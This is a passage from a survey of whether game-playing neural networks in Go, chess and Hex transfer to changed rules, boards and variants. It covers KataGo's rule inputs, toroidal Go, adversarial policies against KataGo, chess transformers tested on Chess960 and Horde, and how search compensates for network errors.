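Fujita trained the fine-tuned and fresh networks for much longer, up to 3,000 iterations. The fine-tuned networks had first trained for only 200 iterations on the small board, which added little to their total training time. In Gomoku they stayed ahead throughout. In Othello they also did better, mostly early on, and in Connect 4 there was little or no benefit. The lasting lead in Gomoku is hard to explain by extra training alone, especially since AlphaViT's ratings in that game had levelled off or declined after about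 1,000 iterations. Training on the small board seems to have led the networks to a better solution than the fresh networks found from random weights.

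## Which changes to the rules of Go can a network follow?

Besides komi and board size, KataGo has settings for five rules of Go. KataGo's rules page gives these options:

| Rule | Options | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ko | Simple, positional superko, situational superko | Simple ko forbids restoring the position before the opponent's last move. Positional superko forbids any earlier position. Situational superko forbids it only with the same player to move. |
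| Scoring | Area, territory | Area scoring counts stones on the board, while territory scoring counts captures instead |
| Suicide | Allowed, forbidden | Decides whether a move may remove two or more of the player's own stones |
| Tax | None, seki, all | "Seki" gives no points for empty space in a standoff where neither side can safely attack. "All" also costs a player two points for each separate living group. |
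| Button | Used, not used | Gives half a point to the first player who passes |

Wu's 2019 network has two input numbers for the ko rule and one for suicide. Like komi, they enter through a learned weight for each channel. A separate plane marks the points where the ko rule currently forbids a move. The 2019 network has no input numbers for scoring, tax or the button. KataGo added those rules later, presumably with more inputs of the same kind.

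Each of these numbers labels a rule without describing it. The network learns what the number for suicide means from training games that had the same number.

### One position, four results

Suppose a 7x7 game at komi 8.5 is almost over. Neither player has captured any stones, both have the same number of stones on the board, and it is Black's turn. Black's stones and surrounded space come to 28 points and White's come to 20, which leaves one neutral point. Black has two separate living groups and White has one.

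| Rules | Black's best move | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Area scoring | The neutral point | Black wins by 0.5 |
| Territory scoring | The neutral point or a pass | White wins by 0.5 |
| Area scoring with the button | The neutral point | Tie |
| Area scoring with the full group tax | The neutral point | White wins by 1.5 |

Under area scoring, Black takes the neutral point and leads by 29 points to 28.5. If Black passes instead, White takes the point and wins by 1.5. Under territory scoring, the neutral point is worth nothing, and Black's lead of eight is too small to win. With the button, Black takes the neutral point, then White is the first to pass and gains the half point that ties the game. Under the group tax, Black loses four points and White loses two.

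The scoring rule can determine which player should win from the empty board. On a 7x7 board with komi 8.5, Black should win under area scoring and lose under territory scoring, because 8.5 lies between the fair komi values for the two rules in KataGo's opening books. According to KataGo's notes on 7x7, such differences usually depend on who makes the last move, because that stone is worth a point under area scoring.

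The books give different results for the same board, which is some evidence that KataGo can follow the scoring setting. But they come from very deep searches in which the program, rather than the network, scored finished games. Evaluating the empty 7x7 board at komi 8.5 under both settings, without search, would test the network more directly.

### Did every combination occur in training?

The options in the first table allow 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations. KataGo doesn't support the button with territory scoring, which rules out 18 of them and leaves 54.

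Early KataGo networks were trained on far fewer rules. An early version of KataGo's documentation says that short test runs produced networks whose play was consistent with having learned Japanese rules. The developer then turned those rules off in longer runs to simplify the work for the paper, and left the group tax and the button for later. The rules page for version 1.3 announced a full training run with the expanded rules.

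In *More questions about supporting Daoqi in KataGo*, gcao (2022) asked about a training configuration with suicide set to "false,true". Another user explained that half the games would allow suicide, and Wu confirmed it. If KataGo chose its other rules the same way, independently and with equal shares for each option, the rarest supported combination would make up about 1.4% of games. KataGo's official runs may have used different shares.

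A rule can be common in training and still seldom affect the game. According to the notes to KataGo's opening books, naturally occurring positions rarely depend on the ko rule, so the network may learn little about the difference between two ko rules even from many games. For the same reason, an unfamiliar ko rule may do little harm in ordinary play, although the survey in the first section ranks new categories as the hardest kind of change.

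KataGo's developer expects some new repetition rules to work without retraining. Many Chinese tournaments forbid "sending two, returning one", in which a player lets the opponent capture two stones and then takes one back, which can repeat the position. According to KataGo's current rules page, a network trained under simple ko should work fine in a program that adds this ban, and retraining probably wouldn't be necessary if long cycles were decided by the number of captured stones. These predictions are reasonable because the program can enforce the rule during search, but the page includes no test results.

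Neither Wu's paper nor KataGo's rules pages reports a test on a combination of rules deliberately left out of training. One could train a small network on every supported combination except area scoring with both the button and the group tax, then test it on that one. Nearly finished positions like the one above would be the most useful for this test, because their correct results are known.

### A board without edges

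In toroidal Go, also called Daoqi, the top edge of the board connects to the bottom and the left edge to the right, so every point has four neighbours and there are no sides or corners. KataGo has no input for this rule. In *Question about KataGo* (2020), gcao asked how to adapt the program and assumed that changing the code for finding adjacent points would be enough.

Wu replied that the network would still have serious problems at the joined edges. An ordinary convolution pads the board with zeros past the right edge, but on a torus the left edge comes next. Neighboring stones on the two edges are therefore 18 steps apart in a 19x19 array, and information about one has to travel across the whole board to reach the other.

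Wu expected this to be "disastrous for the inductive bias of the net", meaning the assumptions built into its design. A convolutional network can normally recognise the same shape anywhere on the board. Here it would have to learn each shape again where that shape crosses an edge or a corner, and use many of its channels to carry information from one side to the other. Wu acknowledged that a network might eventually learn to do this, but it would use a lot of its capacity.

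gcao then suggested generating extra training games by shifting the centre of the board. Wu doubted that this would fix the problem. The network would see more examples of shapes that cross an edge, but its convolutions would still treat the two halves as far apart.

His solution was circular convolution, which replaces the zeros beyond each edge with values from the opposite side. For a 5x5 filter on a 19x19 board, the program adds a border two points wide, making a 23x23 array, and the convolution reduces it back to 19x19. Every layer that uses neighbouring points needs such a border.

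Wu gave an example with a row of six numbers, 1, 0, 2, 3, 0, 0, and a filter that adds each number to its right neighbour. Circular convolution treats the row as a loop, so the last number's right neighbour is the first, and the result is 1, 2, 5, 3, 0, 1. With zero padding, the last result would be 0. If the same loop starts two places later, the row is 2, 3, 0, 0, 1, 0. Circular convolution then gives 5, 3, 0, 1, 1, 2, which is the earlier result also started two places later. With zero padding, the results would depend on where one cuts the loop.

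A network with circular convolutions processes points at the edge of the array the same way as all others, so it doesn't need shifted training games. Even with circular convolutions, KataGo's existing weights might not play toroidal Go well, because they come from games in which corners are the easiest places to surround territory, and a torus has no corners. One could test this by putting circular convolutions into a standard network and playing it against a network trained on toroidal Go.

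gcao trained new weights instead. An early attempt stopped improving before it reached dan level and sometimes passed in the middle of a game. Wu pointed out a possible bug: the code joined the edges of the array, so on a smaller board in a mixed batch, the wrapped edge would meet empty padding instead of the other side of the board.

The next month gcao (2022), in *KataGo + Daoqi = Success*, reported a strong 20-block network after more than two weeks of training on one consumer GPU and about 100,000 games. In the training log, each of the first 23 candidate networks beat its predecessor, but 7 of the next 28 did not. gcao, an amateur 6-dan, lost to the network even with four handicap stones and judged it to be professional level. That estimate depends on ranks in ordinary Go carrying over to toroidal Go, and the post includes no matches against other strong players. Still, the design can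 evidently learn the game when the convolutions match the board.

### Other variants

hzyhhzy, who made the kill-all Go network, has adapted KataGo to dozens of other games in a project called KataGoMo. The list of games in Ecosyste.ms' *katagomo*, a copy of the project's description from 2025, includes these Go variants:

- Go on a hexagonal grid
- Capture Go, in which players compete to capture stones instead of territory
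- a game in which each captured stone is worth four points
- a game in which a player may not move near the last stone
- a game in which a move removes the player's own stones first if they have no liberties.

It doesn't include toroidal Go.

For a new game, hzyhhzy changes the rules in the C++ code and then trains a network on games played under them. The Python code that defines and trains the network usually stays the same. Even on a hexagonal grid, the network can use ordinary convolutions, because all six neighbours of a point lie within a 3x3 square when the grid is stored as a slanted square grid. These games require new weights, but a torus also requires a change to the network's calculation.

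Training on changed rules takes modest compute by the standards of Go programs. In *KataGomo*, hzyhhzy lists training times on a single RTX 4090 GPU of 18 days for hexagonal Go, 18 for capture Go and 6 for another modified form of Go. It's unclear from the list which runs started with the weights of an ordinary Go network.

These projects show that retraining works, but they don't measure how badly an unchanged network would play. The best evidence on that comes from an experiment by Soemers and colleagues, in which a network trained to connect in Hex lost every game of misère Hex, where connecting loses. A Go network would probably have a similar problem in capture Go, because it would give up a few stones for territory as it does in ordinary Go.

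### Did KataGo lose by passing, or by a technicality?

A network may also fail to follow a rule that its input does include. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit a fixed KataGo network. The opponent won more than 99% of its games when KataGo played without search, although amateurs could easily beat the opponent.

In its first successful strategy, the attacker made a small secure area and left scattered stones, which people would regard as dead, in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, and the game ended. Wang and colleagues scored the games using Tromp-Taylor area scoring, described in the first section, which leaves dead stones on the board.

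Suppose each side has 50 stones on a 19x19 board. Forty of the attacker's stones surround 25 empty points in a corner, and the other ten are dead stones scattered among KataGo's. The remaining 236 empty points form one region that touches both colours, so they count for neither side. The attacker has 75 points and KataGo has 50. If the players removed the ten dead stones before scoring, KataGo would win by 296 to 65.

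Critics attributed KataGo's losses after passing to a mismatch of rules. Human players normally agree on which stones are dead, and by that custom KataGo had won overwhelmingly. Wang and colleagues replied that they had set KataGo to Tromp-Taylor rules, under which passing was a mistake. Those rules are standard in computer Go, and KataGo had trained on them.

KataGo's documentation mostly supports the reply. KataGo has separate settings for the rules that make up Tromp-Taylor, which are positional superko, area scoring, suicide allowed and no tax. Wu also used Tromp-Taylor rules to test his 2019 networks. The human custom has its own setting, *friendlyPassOk*, which is off in KataGo's listing for Tromp-Taylor.

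The only difference between the scoring used in training and plain Tromp-Taylor scoring was that the program removed stones from "pass-alive territory" before counting. This is space surrounded by groups that can't be captured even if their owner always passes. Every point in such a space, with at most one exception, must be next to one of those groups. The large open region in the example wouldn't qualify, so KataGo would lose under its own training rules too.

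Territory scoring may help explain the mistake. In KataGo's version, two cleanup phases follow the first two passes. In the second phase, each move earns a point, which makes up for the territory a player fills while capturing dead stones. An early pass is therefore often harmless under territory scoring but can lose the game under area scoring. A network has to use the scoring input to tell these cases apart, and self-play may have produced few positions where failing to do so would lose a huge lead. This explanation is a hypothesis, since many other features of the positions were also unusual.

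The critics are right that the result is weak evidence about KataGo's ability to surround territory or capture stones. But it does show that an input the network was trained with can fail to produce the right behaviour in unusual positions. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* describes the later cyclic attack, which doesn't depend on scoring because it wins by killing a large circular group.

Another attack described on that site may involve the ko rule. It used a "sending two, receiving one" position to make a December 2023 network give away two stones for no clear reason, and it won 91% of games even when KataGo searched with 512 visits per move. Repeating the attack under simple ko and both forms of superko would show whether its success depends on the ko rule.

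### A trained input, a new combination, or no input

If a network receives a rule as an input, and that input varied in training, as it did for area and territory scoring, the network can learn to follow the rule in the positions that training covered. The passing games show that it may still play incorrectly in other positions.

A new combination of familiar rules can require a move that neither rule requires on its own. In the earlier 7x7 position, with territory scoring and the button, Black should pass at once to take the button, because its half point ties the game. If Black takes the neutral point first, White passes and wins by a full point. Under area scoring with the button, Black would lose by passing at once. A network that had learned to fill neutral points before taking the button would choose the wrong move under territory scoring, even if it had seen both territory scoring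 and the button in training. Wu told gcao that a network "may or may not work well at first" under rules it has never seen.

A network can misjudge positions under a rule setting it was trained on if the program later changes what that setting means. In December 2020, a post in *KataGo rules bug* (2020) described an error in how the program applied Japanese ko rules after normal play had ended. Around the start of 2021, KataGo revised its rules to correct the treatment of double-ko death, where a group is dead although it can keep recapturing in one of two kos. According to KataGo's rules page, networks trained under the old rules may still misjudge these positions. Their input still indicates territory scoring, but they learned what that means from games played under the old rules.

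If a network has no input for a rule, the user has no setting to change. To make the network's estimates reflect the rule, a developer has to retrain it for the new game, or add an input for the rule and train with it.

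## Can chess networks play variants they never saw?

The chess networks tested on variants receive the position, whose turn it is and details such as castling rights, but no input that specifies what counts as winning. If the same position occurs in two games with different goals, such a network gives the same move probabilities and evaluation in both. Running it on a variant therefore shows what carries over from chess when the input doesn't indicate that the game has changed.

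The position itself can still show that the game is a variant. Chess960's shuffled back rank is visible on the board, and so is White's missing king in Horde, although a network trained only on ordinary chess has not learned how to handle a missing king.

### An early result at Chess960

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained transformers on positions from 10 million human games on the chess server Lichess. Stockfish, a very strong engine that relies on search, had estimated the winning chance after every legal move in each position, and the networks learned to predict those estimates. The program plays the legal move with the highest predicted winning chance, without any search.

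Ruoss and colleagues' smallest network, with 9 million parameters, played mostly against other programs on Lichess. It reached a rating of 2054 at blitz (standard chess at a few minutes per game) but only 1539 at Chess960. The researchers concluded that the new starting positions were too different from the training data for their models to handle.

A drop of 515 points would cut a player's expected score against a former equal from 50% to about 5%. But Lichess rates Chess960 separately, with a different group of players, so the difference between the two ratings only roughly measures lost strength.

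### A larger network and stranger positions

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) ran a much wider set of tests in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. Their 270-million-parameter transformer was trained on the same Lichess positions, but only to predict the move that Stockfish ranked best.

Before training, the researchers removed positions with more pieces of one kind than a player starts with, such as three white queens, and positions where a player has two bishops on squares of the same colour. In ordinary chess, these arise only when a pawn reaches the last rank and becomes another piece. The filter removed about 2.5 million of 528 million positions, so the network was still trained on nearly everything that happens in standard games.

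The graph network that moved from 5x5 to 8x8 chess received the legal moves as part of its input, and the program of Ruoss and colleagues considered only legal moves. This transformer instead chose from a list of 1,968 possible moves without receiving the legal ones, and an illegal choice counted as an error. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a random choice from the list would be legal about 1.5% of the time.

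Mészáros and colleagues tested the network on about 1,000 positions of each type. The most extreme type, Knights and Rooks, gives White a king, two to four rooks and three to fifteen knights against a lone black king.

| Test positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Familiar game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
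| Puzzles of the types removed from training | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Game positions with extra pieces of one kind | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Game positions with two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% | 84.6% |
| Knights and Rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

### Following the rules and choosing well

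The network almost always followed the rules of movement in the unfamiliar puzzles. It chose only four illegal moves, each of which moved a pinned piece and exposed its own king to check. A pin was present in 342 of the positions.

Pins cannot explain the errors in Knights and Rooks, because a lone king cannot pin anything. In about one position in ten, the network must have broken a more basic rule, for example by moving a piece onto a square that another white piece occupied. Still, making a legal move 90% of the time is far above chance for positions that look nothing like a normal game.

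A piece moves the same way wherever it stands, so a network that has learned how it moves can apply that knowledge on almost any board. Whether a move is good depends on the whole position, and the results on move quality are harder to interpret.

On the puzzles, agreement with Stockfish fell by only 2.8 percentage points, which is within the sampling error for two sets of 1,000. The network solved 54.7% of the unfamiliar puzzles from start to finish, compared with 58.8% of the familiar ones. Puzzles are a good test of move quality because they have only one good move at each turn, except when several moves give immediate checkmate.

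Agreement fell much further in the unfamiliar game positions, but some of that drop may not reflect worse play. A player with an extra queen often has many winning moves, and Stockfish's first choice among them is partly arbitrary. Even in familiar test positions, the Stockfish version used for judging and the older version that labelled the data chose the same move in only 63 of 100 cases. Playing the positions out would show whether the network's different choices lose any games.

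In Knights and Rooks, the network's moves match Stockfish's about as often as random legal moves would. White has very roughly 65 legal moves in such a position, so a random one would be Stockfish's top move about 1.5% of the time and in its top ten about 15%. The network's figures are 2.0% and 13.8%. White is so far ahead that many of the network's moves may still have been winning.

### Familiar first moves on unfamiliar boards

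In the Chess960 starting positions, the network often played standard opening moves. It chose d2–d4 or c2–c4 in 695 of the 959 positions. Stockfish chose one of these moves in only 267 and used the other pawns much more evenly.

The network still adapted somewhat to the shuffled pieces behind the pawns. Its first moves agreed with Stockfish's 22.7% of the time, compared with about 12% if they had the same overall frequencies but no connection to the position.

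The high top-ten figure of 88.8% is weak evidence on this question, because a Chess960 starting position has at most 20 legal moves. Mészáros and colleagues point out that only about 12 of these are realistic candidates, since both players almost always advance a pawn two squares instead of one.

### Why do two measures of Chess960 strength disagree?

Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play whole games. In a tournament for each variant, it played 100 games against each of five weakened versions of Stockfish, set to levels 0 through 4 out of 20. For Horde they used Fairy-Stockfish, which supports chess variants, because ordinary Stockfish cannot pursue Black's goal. The network also played on Lichess.

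| | Standard chess | Chess960 | Horde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the tournament | 3rd of 6 | 5th of 6 | 6th of 6 |
| Tournament score | 61% | 36% | 15% |
| Lichess rating | 1550 ± 45 | 1571 ± 51 | 1178 ± 68 |
| Share of Lichess players rated lower | 48.5% | 42.9% | 8.4% |
| Lichess games | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Share of those games against humans | 14% | 57% | 76% |

The standard Lichess rating in the table is for bullet, which is even faster than blitz. The network lost a lot of strength at Chess960 according to the tournament results, but almost none according to the Lichess ratings.

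Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the opponents. Stockfish searches for the best move the same way in both games, so a shuffled back rank hardly weakens it. Human players rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings, and Chess960 deprives both them and the network of these. A rating measures strength relative to opponents, so it may hardly change if both sides get weaker. This explanation also fits the earlier result of Ruoss and colleagues, whose network played mostly against programs and lost 515 points.

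The tournament shows that the network's trouble with shuffled starts extends into the middlegame. Full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in each Chess960 game, yet the network still lost strength in the positions that followed. The standard games also skipped the opening, but they began from well-known book lines, which many of the human games in the training data would have followed.

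The mix of opponents on Lichess could have raised the Chess960 rating for another reason. In standard chess, Ruoss and colleagues' largest network was rated 2895 against humans but only 2299 against bots. They suggest that humans resign lost games sooner, that bots punish tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. The share of humans among the opponents of Mészáros and colleagues' network was four times as high in Chess960 as in bullet, so its rating might have risen even if Chess960 were no harder for humans than standard chess.

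The Chess960 rating itself is also uncertain. The network won 23% of its games and drew 14% against opponents with an average rating of 2041. If the opponents had all been rated close to that average, this score would imply a rating of about 1890, more than 300 points above the reported one. The opponents probably varied widely in strength, or the rating had not yet settled. The tournament is better evidence because the network faced the same levels of Stockfish in both games, although it included no network trained specifically on Chess960 for comparison.

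### Horde and the missing king

Horde changes the goal only for Black, since White still has to checkmate the black king. The network chose legal moves 94.7% of the time as White and 97.2% as Black. At those rates, it would choose 40 legal moves in a row in about one game in nine as White and one in three as Black. The study doesn't describe what happened after an illegal choice, which could affect the results.

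According to the study's text, the network won 31 of 250 Horde tournament games as White and 76 of 250 as Black. But the study's results table gives 45 wins as Black, since White won 205 of those 250 games and no Horde game in the tournament was drawn. The 76 is the total for both colours, which matches the overall score of 15%.

Mészáros and colleagues note that the network did better as Black, which had the new goal, than as White, which had 36 pawns and the usual goal. However, Black was the easier side in this tournament, winning 613 of the 1,000 games between versions of Fairy-Stockfish. A fairer comparison is between the network's results and those of the weakest version, level 0, against the same four opponents.

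| Player | Wins as White, out of 200 | Wins as Black, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 20 | 24 |
| Fairy-Stockfish, level 0 | 11 | 54 |

As White, with the familiar goal, the network did at least as well as level 0. As Black, it won fewer than half as many games. One would expect the opposite if it had adapted well to the new goal.

The network didn't need to adapt to Horde to win as Black. In ordinary chess, Stockfish's preferred moves often capture undefended pieces or stop pawns from promoting, and both are useful when the goal is to capture 36 pawns. Mészáros and colleagues write that, as Black, the network "learns the strategy that capturing pieces is advantageous". But its weights never changed during the Horde games, so it must have learned this from ordinary chess.

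One could test this by adding a white king to Horde positions, on a square where Black can't attack it soon. If the network mostly chose the same moves with and without the king, the king's absence would have little effect on its play as Black. One could also enter the tournament with a simple program that captures whenever a capture is safe. If this program won as often as the network, the network's wins would not be evidence of a new strategy.

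### A new AlphaZero for every variant

DeepMind's work on chess variants avoided the problem of transfer. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues made nine small changes to the rules of chess and trained a separate network from random weights for each one. All the networks had the same design and were trained for a million steps. There were no other strong players of these variants to compare them with, so the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik helped assess the quality of play.

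The networks made frequent use of the new rules:

| Variant | New option | How often it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn-sideways | Pawns may step sideways | 99.6% of games |
| Pawn-back | Pawns may step backwards | 96.3% of games |
| Torpedo | Pawns may advance two squares from anywhere | 94% of games |
| Semi-torpedo | Pawns may also advance two squares from their third rank | 88% of games |
| Self-capture | Players may capture their own pieces | 52.5% of games |
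| Stalemate=win | Leaving the opponent without a legal move wins | 37.2% of decisive games |

The last figure is somewhat inflated because AlphaZero often chose stalemate where it could have given checkmate instead.

A new movement rule can also change the value of positions that look normal. In one game where pawns could move only one square at a time, Black placed a knight where, in ordinary chess, a white pawn could advance two squares and attack two knights at once. The variant forbids that advance, so the knight was safe. A network trained on ordinary chess would probably rate Black's move poorly. A legal-move generator could not correct that evaluation, but a search might.

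Unlike Horde, Stalemate=win changes only the goal of chess. The board, pieces and legal moves stay the same, so an ordinary network's input doesn't show that the rule has changed. The network would evaluate an ending as a draw even if the stronger side could force stalemate and win. Earlier in the game, it might play almost as well as a network trained on the variant. At one second per move, White scored 53.0% in this variant and 51.8% in ordinary chess, so the new rule didn't greatly change the balance between White and Black.

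Tomašev and colleagues took these figures from games in which each network played itself under the rules it was trained on. These games show that the AlphaZero method can learn each variant, but they don't measure how much strength a network trained on ordinary chess would lose when playing one. A match under Stalemate=win rules between the ordinary network and the one trained on that variant would measure that loss.

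### Leela Chess Zero and unusual armies

Leela Chess Zero is a volunteer project that rebuilt AlphaZero for chess. Its users have tried standard networks on many altered positions, always with search.

In Leela Chess Zero's *CCCC Leela-Komodo event for 3rd place and Chess variants tournament!* (2018), a contributor tested one of these networks from five starting positions. The network played two games from each position against Stockfish and two weaker engines, Ethereal and Andscacs.

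| Starting position | Points out of 6 |
|---|---|
| White's pieces start one rank further forward | 4.5 |
| White has no f-pawn | 3 |
| White has seven knights, and Black has none | 1 |
| "Vertical Chess", which soon leads to several queens | 1 |
| Queens replace all the rooks | 0 |

Six games per position are too few for a precise estimate, but the descriptions of play match the scores. The network played normal chess from the first two positions. With three queens on each side, it gave up a queen for a knight and rated its position as favourable when it was close to being checkmated.

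A lack of game history could have weakened the network in every test. Its input includes the previous seven positions as well as the current one, but a game that starts from a set position has no previous positions. In an example from the same post, a network with no history ignored an attack on its queen until the search had examined about 250,000 positions. When given two half-moves of history, it moved the queen at once. But the network also lacked history in the two positions where it did well, so this can't be the main reason it played so badly in the others.

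Laskos (2018), in *Leela is more Chess-domain specific than regular Chess engines*, measured how much strength Leela lost against conventional engines at 0.3 seconds per move. The network did about 100 Elo worse than in ordinary chess when both sides had only knights, pawns and a king, and about 300 Elo worse when they had many queens and rooks.

He had expected the convolutions to cause trouble with queens and rooks because these pieces have a long range. That may explain part of the larger loss, but not why the network also did worse with knights, which move only a short distance. Unfamiliar combinations of pieces are a simpler explanation for both results.

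### Leela Chess Zero at Chess960

Chess960 seems to have weakened Leela Chess Zero's standard networks much less. *Leela doing well in chess 960 in TCEC!* (Nay Lin Tun, 2020) reported in November 2020 that the program was the only one still undefeated in the Chess960 event of a major engine championship. A developer quoted in the thread said that its network was not adapted to the variant and, for example, could not tell which of the opponent's rooks could still be used to castle.

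Replies in the thread gave reasons for caution. One estimated that older networks lost more than 50 Elo in Chess960. Another noted that the program drew all six games against Ethereal, although it was about 200 Elo stronger in standard chess. With that lead, it would be expected to score about 4.6 points out of six instead of three, but draws are common between strong engines and six games are too few to prove much. Two of its rivals also used neural networks without Chess960 training, so its unbeaten record against them doesn't show that it kept its full strength.

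The project had already begun to support the variant properly. The thread *Lc0 soon to support chess960* (2020) describes a new input format that can represent Chess960 castling. In it, Karlson Pfannschmidt announced a small test network, 712574, trained on the variant. A user who tried it found it weak and chose a standard network, 591226, as the baseline for later comparisons. Another user objected that the test network had only just begun training.

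The user who ran the tests expected a fully trained Chess960 network to help mainly early in the game, since later positions look much like standard chess. Tournament results from Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the difference can last longer, at least for a network without search.

### Playing without a knight or a queen

The project also runs programs on Lichess that start games without one of their pieces. This should be a milder change than replacing every rook with a queen, because it changes only the starting position and ordinary games often reach positions where one side is a knight behind.

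Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, from early 2024, estimates the strength of these programs against humans. Without a knight, the program performed at grandmaster level in games with at least five minutes per player, at about 2630 on the rating scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. In much faster games, it won 178 and drew 2 of about 180 against opponents with an average Lichess rating of 2560. Without its queen, its estimated Lichess rating was around 1800.

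These results show that a network can play very well from an objectively lost position, but they don't isolate what the network contributes. The post identifies the knight-odds network only by a number, so it is unclear how much special training helped. The program also uses a "contempt" setting of 450, which makes it evaluate positions as if it had a rating advantage of that size over its opponent. As with KataGo's setting for handicap games, this keeps win estimates from being equally low for every move. Contempt changes how the program interprets the network's estimates without changing the network's input.

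## Can search make up for a network that is out of its range?

Developers program the real rules into the search, so it has one reliable source of information in any setting. Silver and colleagues describe how AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out the position after each move, recognise the end of a game and score it. The search records the true result for simulated lines that reach the end of the game and uses the network's estimate for all others.

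### Where the network's errors enter

Suppose a network trained only at komi 7.5 plays a game without komi. The board is settled, Black leads by five points, and it is Black's turn. Black is winning, but the network gives Black a value of about −0.9, because a five-point lead loses at komi 7.5.

The search begins with the network's move probabilities, which also come from games at komi 7.5. Suppose the search first tries a pass for Black. The network evaluates the resulting position at −0.9 for Black. In the next simulation White passes too, which ends the game, and the program correctly records a win for Black. But White has other moves, such as a pointless stone in Black's territory, and the network still rates White as the likely winner after those. The search therefore sends most of White's later visits there, and the average value of Black's pass falls back towards −0.9. To correct this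 value, the search would have to follow all of White's delays to the end of the game.

If White has just passed, however, Black can end the game at once by passing too. A single visit to that pass returns a value of 1, and the search chooses it. So true results correct the search quickly when the player they favour can force the game to end, but slowly when the opponent can delay it.

Until its lines of play reach the end of the game, the search relies on averaging the network's evaluations. Silver and colleagues argue that the network's errors tend to cancel over a large subtree. This works for random errors. If each evaluation is typically off by 0.3, independently of the others, the average of 100 is off by about 0.03. But if the network also overrates every position after one move by 0.2, that move's average stays 0.2 too high, no matter how many of those positions the search adds.

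### How long does a good move have to wait?

The move probabilities determine how soon the search first looks at a move. The selection formula from the first section, known as PUCT, adds a bonus of c × P × √N / (1 + n) to a move's average value. Here P is the move's policy probability, n is its number of visits, N is the total number of visits to all the alternatives, and c is a constant, set to 1.1 in KataGo.

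Take a good move that the network gives a low probability, and assume that it looks 0.1 worse than the favourite. Before its first visit, its bonus is cP√N. If we ignore the favourite's own bonus, the search tries the move once cP√N exceeds 0.1, i.e. after about (0.1/(cP))² visits. For a later visit, the bonus is divided by 1 + n, so the wait grows with the square of 1 + n. With c = 1, this gives:

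| Policy probability | Visits before the first try | Visits before the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

The favourite's bonus delays the first try somewhat. If the favourite's probability is 0.9, it comes after about 250 visits instead of 100, or 11,700 instead of 10,000.

A search may need to visit a move several times to recognize that it is good. In informal tests, Wu observed that good moves sometimes got a poor first evaluation, which stopped the search from exploring them further. During training, KataGo therefore forces a minimum number of visits to any root move that has had at least one. For a move with probability 0.01 in a search of 800 visits, the minimum is four.

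The search also needs a provisional value for a move it has not tried. KataGo takes the average value of the current position and subtracts up to 0.2. When the search has already explored nearly all the policy probability, it first tries a move with P = 0.01 after about 330 visits and one with P = 0.001 after about 33,000.

AlphaZero instead gives every untried move a starting value of zero (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023, *Diversifying AI*). This makes it sensitive to an error that is the same in every position. If an unfamiliar setting makes the network rate everything at +0.9, an untried move looks 0.9 worse than the favourite, and the search won't try a move with P = 0.01 until the position has had about 8,100 visits. If the network rates everything at −0.9, untried moves look better than those already tried, so the search spreads its visits thinly across many moves. KataGo's provisional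 value for an untried move shifts by the same error, so the error cancels.

Even with a fair policy, a search of this kind can fail to find a deep line. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, analyse a chain of D decisions between two moves with equal policy probabilities. One move ends the game with a reward that shrinks further down the chain. The other continues, and the full reward of 1 comes only at the end. For D = 20 and a bonus constant of 4, their general bound implies that the search needs at least 2^256 visits, or about 10^77, to find the full reward. (They print 2^2048, which doesn't follow from the bound.) Examining every line would take about a million steps.

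The chain is artificial, and Orseau and Munos note that the bound doesn't apply to a search that never revisits finished positions. But it still shows that a correct result at the end of a line doesn't help the search if every signal along the way favors other moves.

### Hex: replacing the network's values

Gao and colleagues separated the two kinds of error in their Hex experiments. They tested move prediction without search, and they also put the networks trained on 9x9 and 13x13 boards into MoHex 2.0's search and played matches against MoHex 2.0 itself, with 10,000 simulations per move on each side.

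They also tested a version that used only the 9x9 network's move probabilities. Like MoHex 2.0, this version evaluated a position by finishing the game with quick moves chosen from simple patterns and seeing who won. Such a playout may contain poor moves, but it always ends with an actual winner because Hex has no draws.

| Board | 9x9 network, its own values | 9x9 network, playouts instead | 13x13 network, its own values |
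|---|---|---|---|
| 9x9 | 72.8% | 68.5% | 67.9% |
| 10x10 | 77.5% | 70.5% | 72.5% |
| 11x11 | 65.7% | 70.7% | 76.4% |
| 12x12 | 58.0% | 67.4% | 75.7% |
| 13x13 | 54.1% | 63.5% | 74.9% |

The final networks won slightly more often on 9x9 and 10x10 when search used their own values instead of playouts, though the difference could be chance. From 11x11 upwards, playouts did better. On 13x13, the 9x9 network was about 160 Elo behind the 13x13 network when both used their own values, and about 95 behind when the 9x9 network used playouts. So bad values caused a good part of the gap, and the 9x9 network's move probabilities were still useful on a board four rows larger than the one it was trained on.

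The PUCT formula suggests why move probabilities might transfer better than values. If a good move has a modest probability, the search just tries it later, and 10,000 simulations are enough to reach many such moves. A wrong value still distorts the search after the move has been tried. Gao and colleagues point out another reason why playouts did well on large boards: MoHex 2.0's playout patterns came mostly from 13x13 games, so that size was within their range.

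These matches don't show how much of the lost strength search restored. Gao and colleagues measured accuracy without search and win rates with it, and the two can't be compared directly. They also kept the number of simulations fixed. Matches between the 9x9 and 13x13 networks at, for example, 1, 100 and 10,000 simulations would show whether more search closes the gap.

### A larger lead with more visits on 50x50

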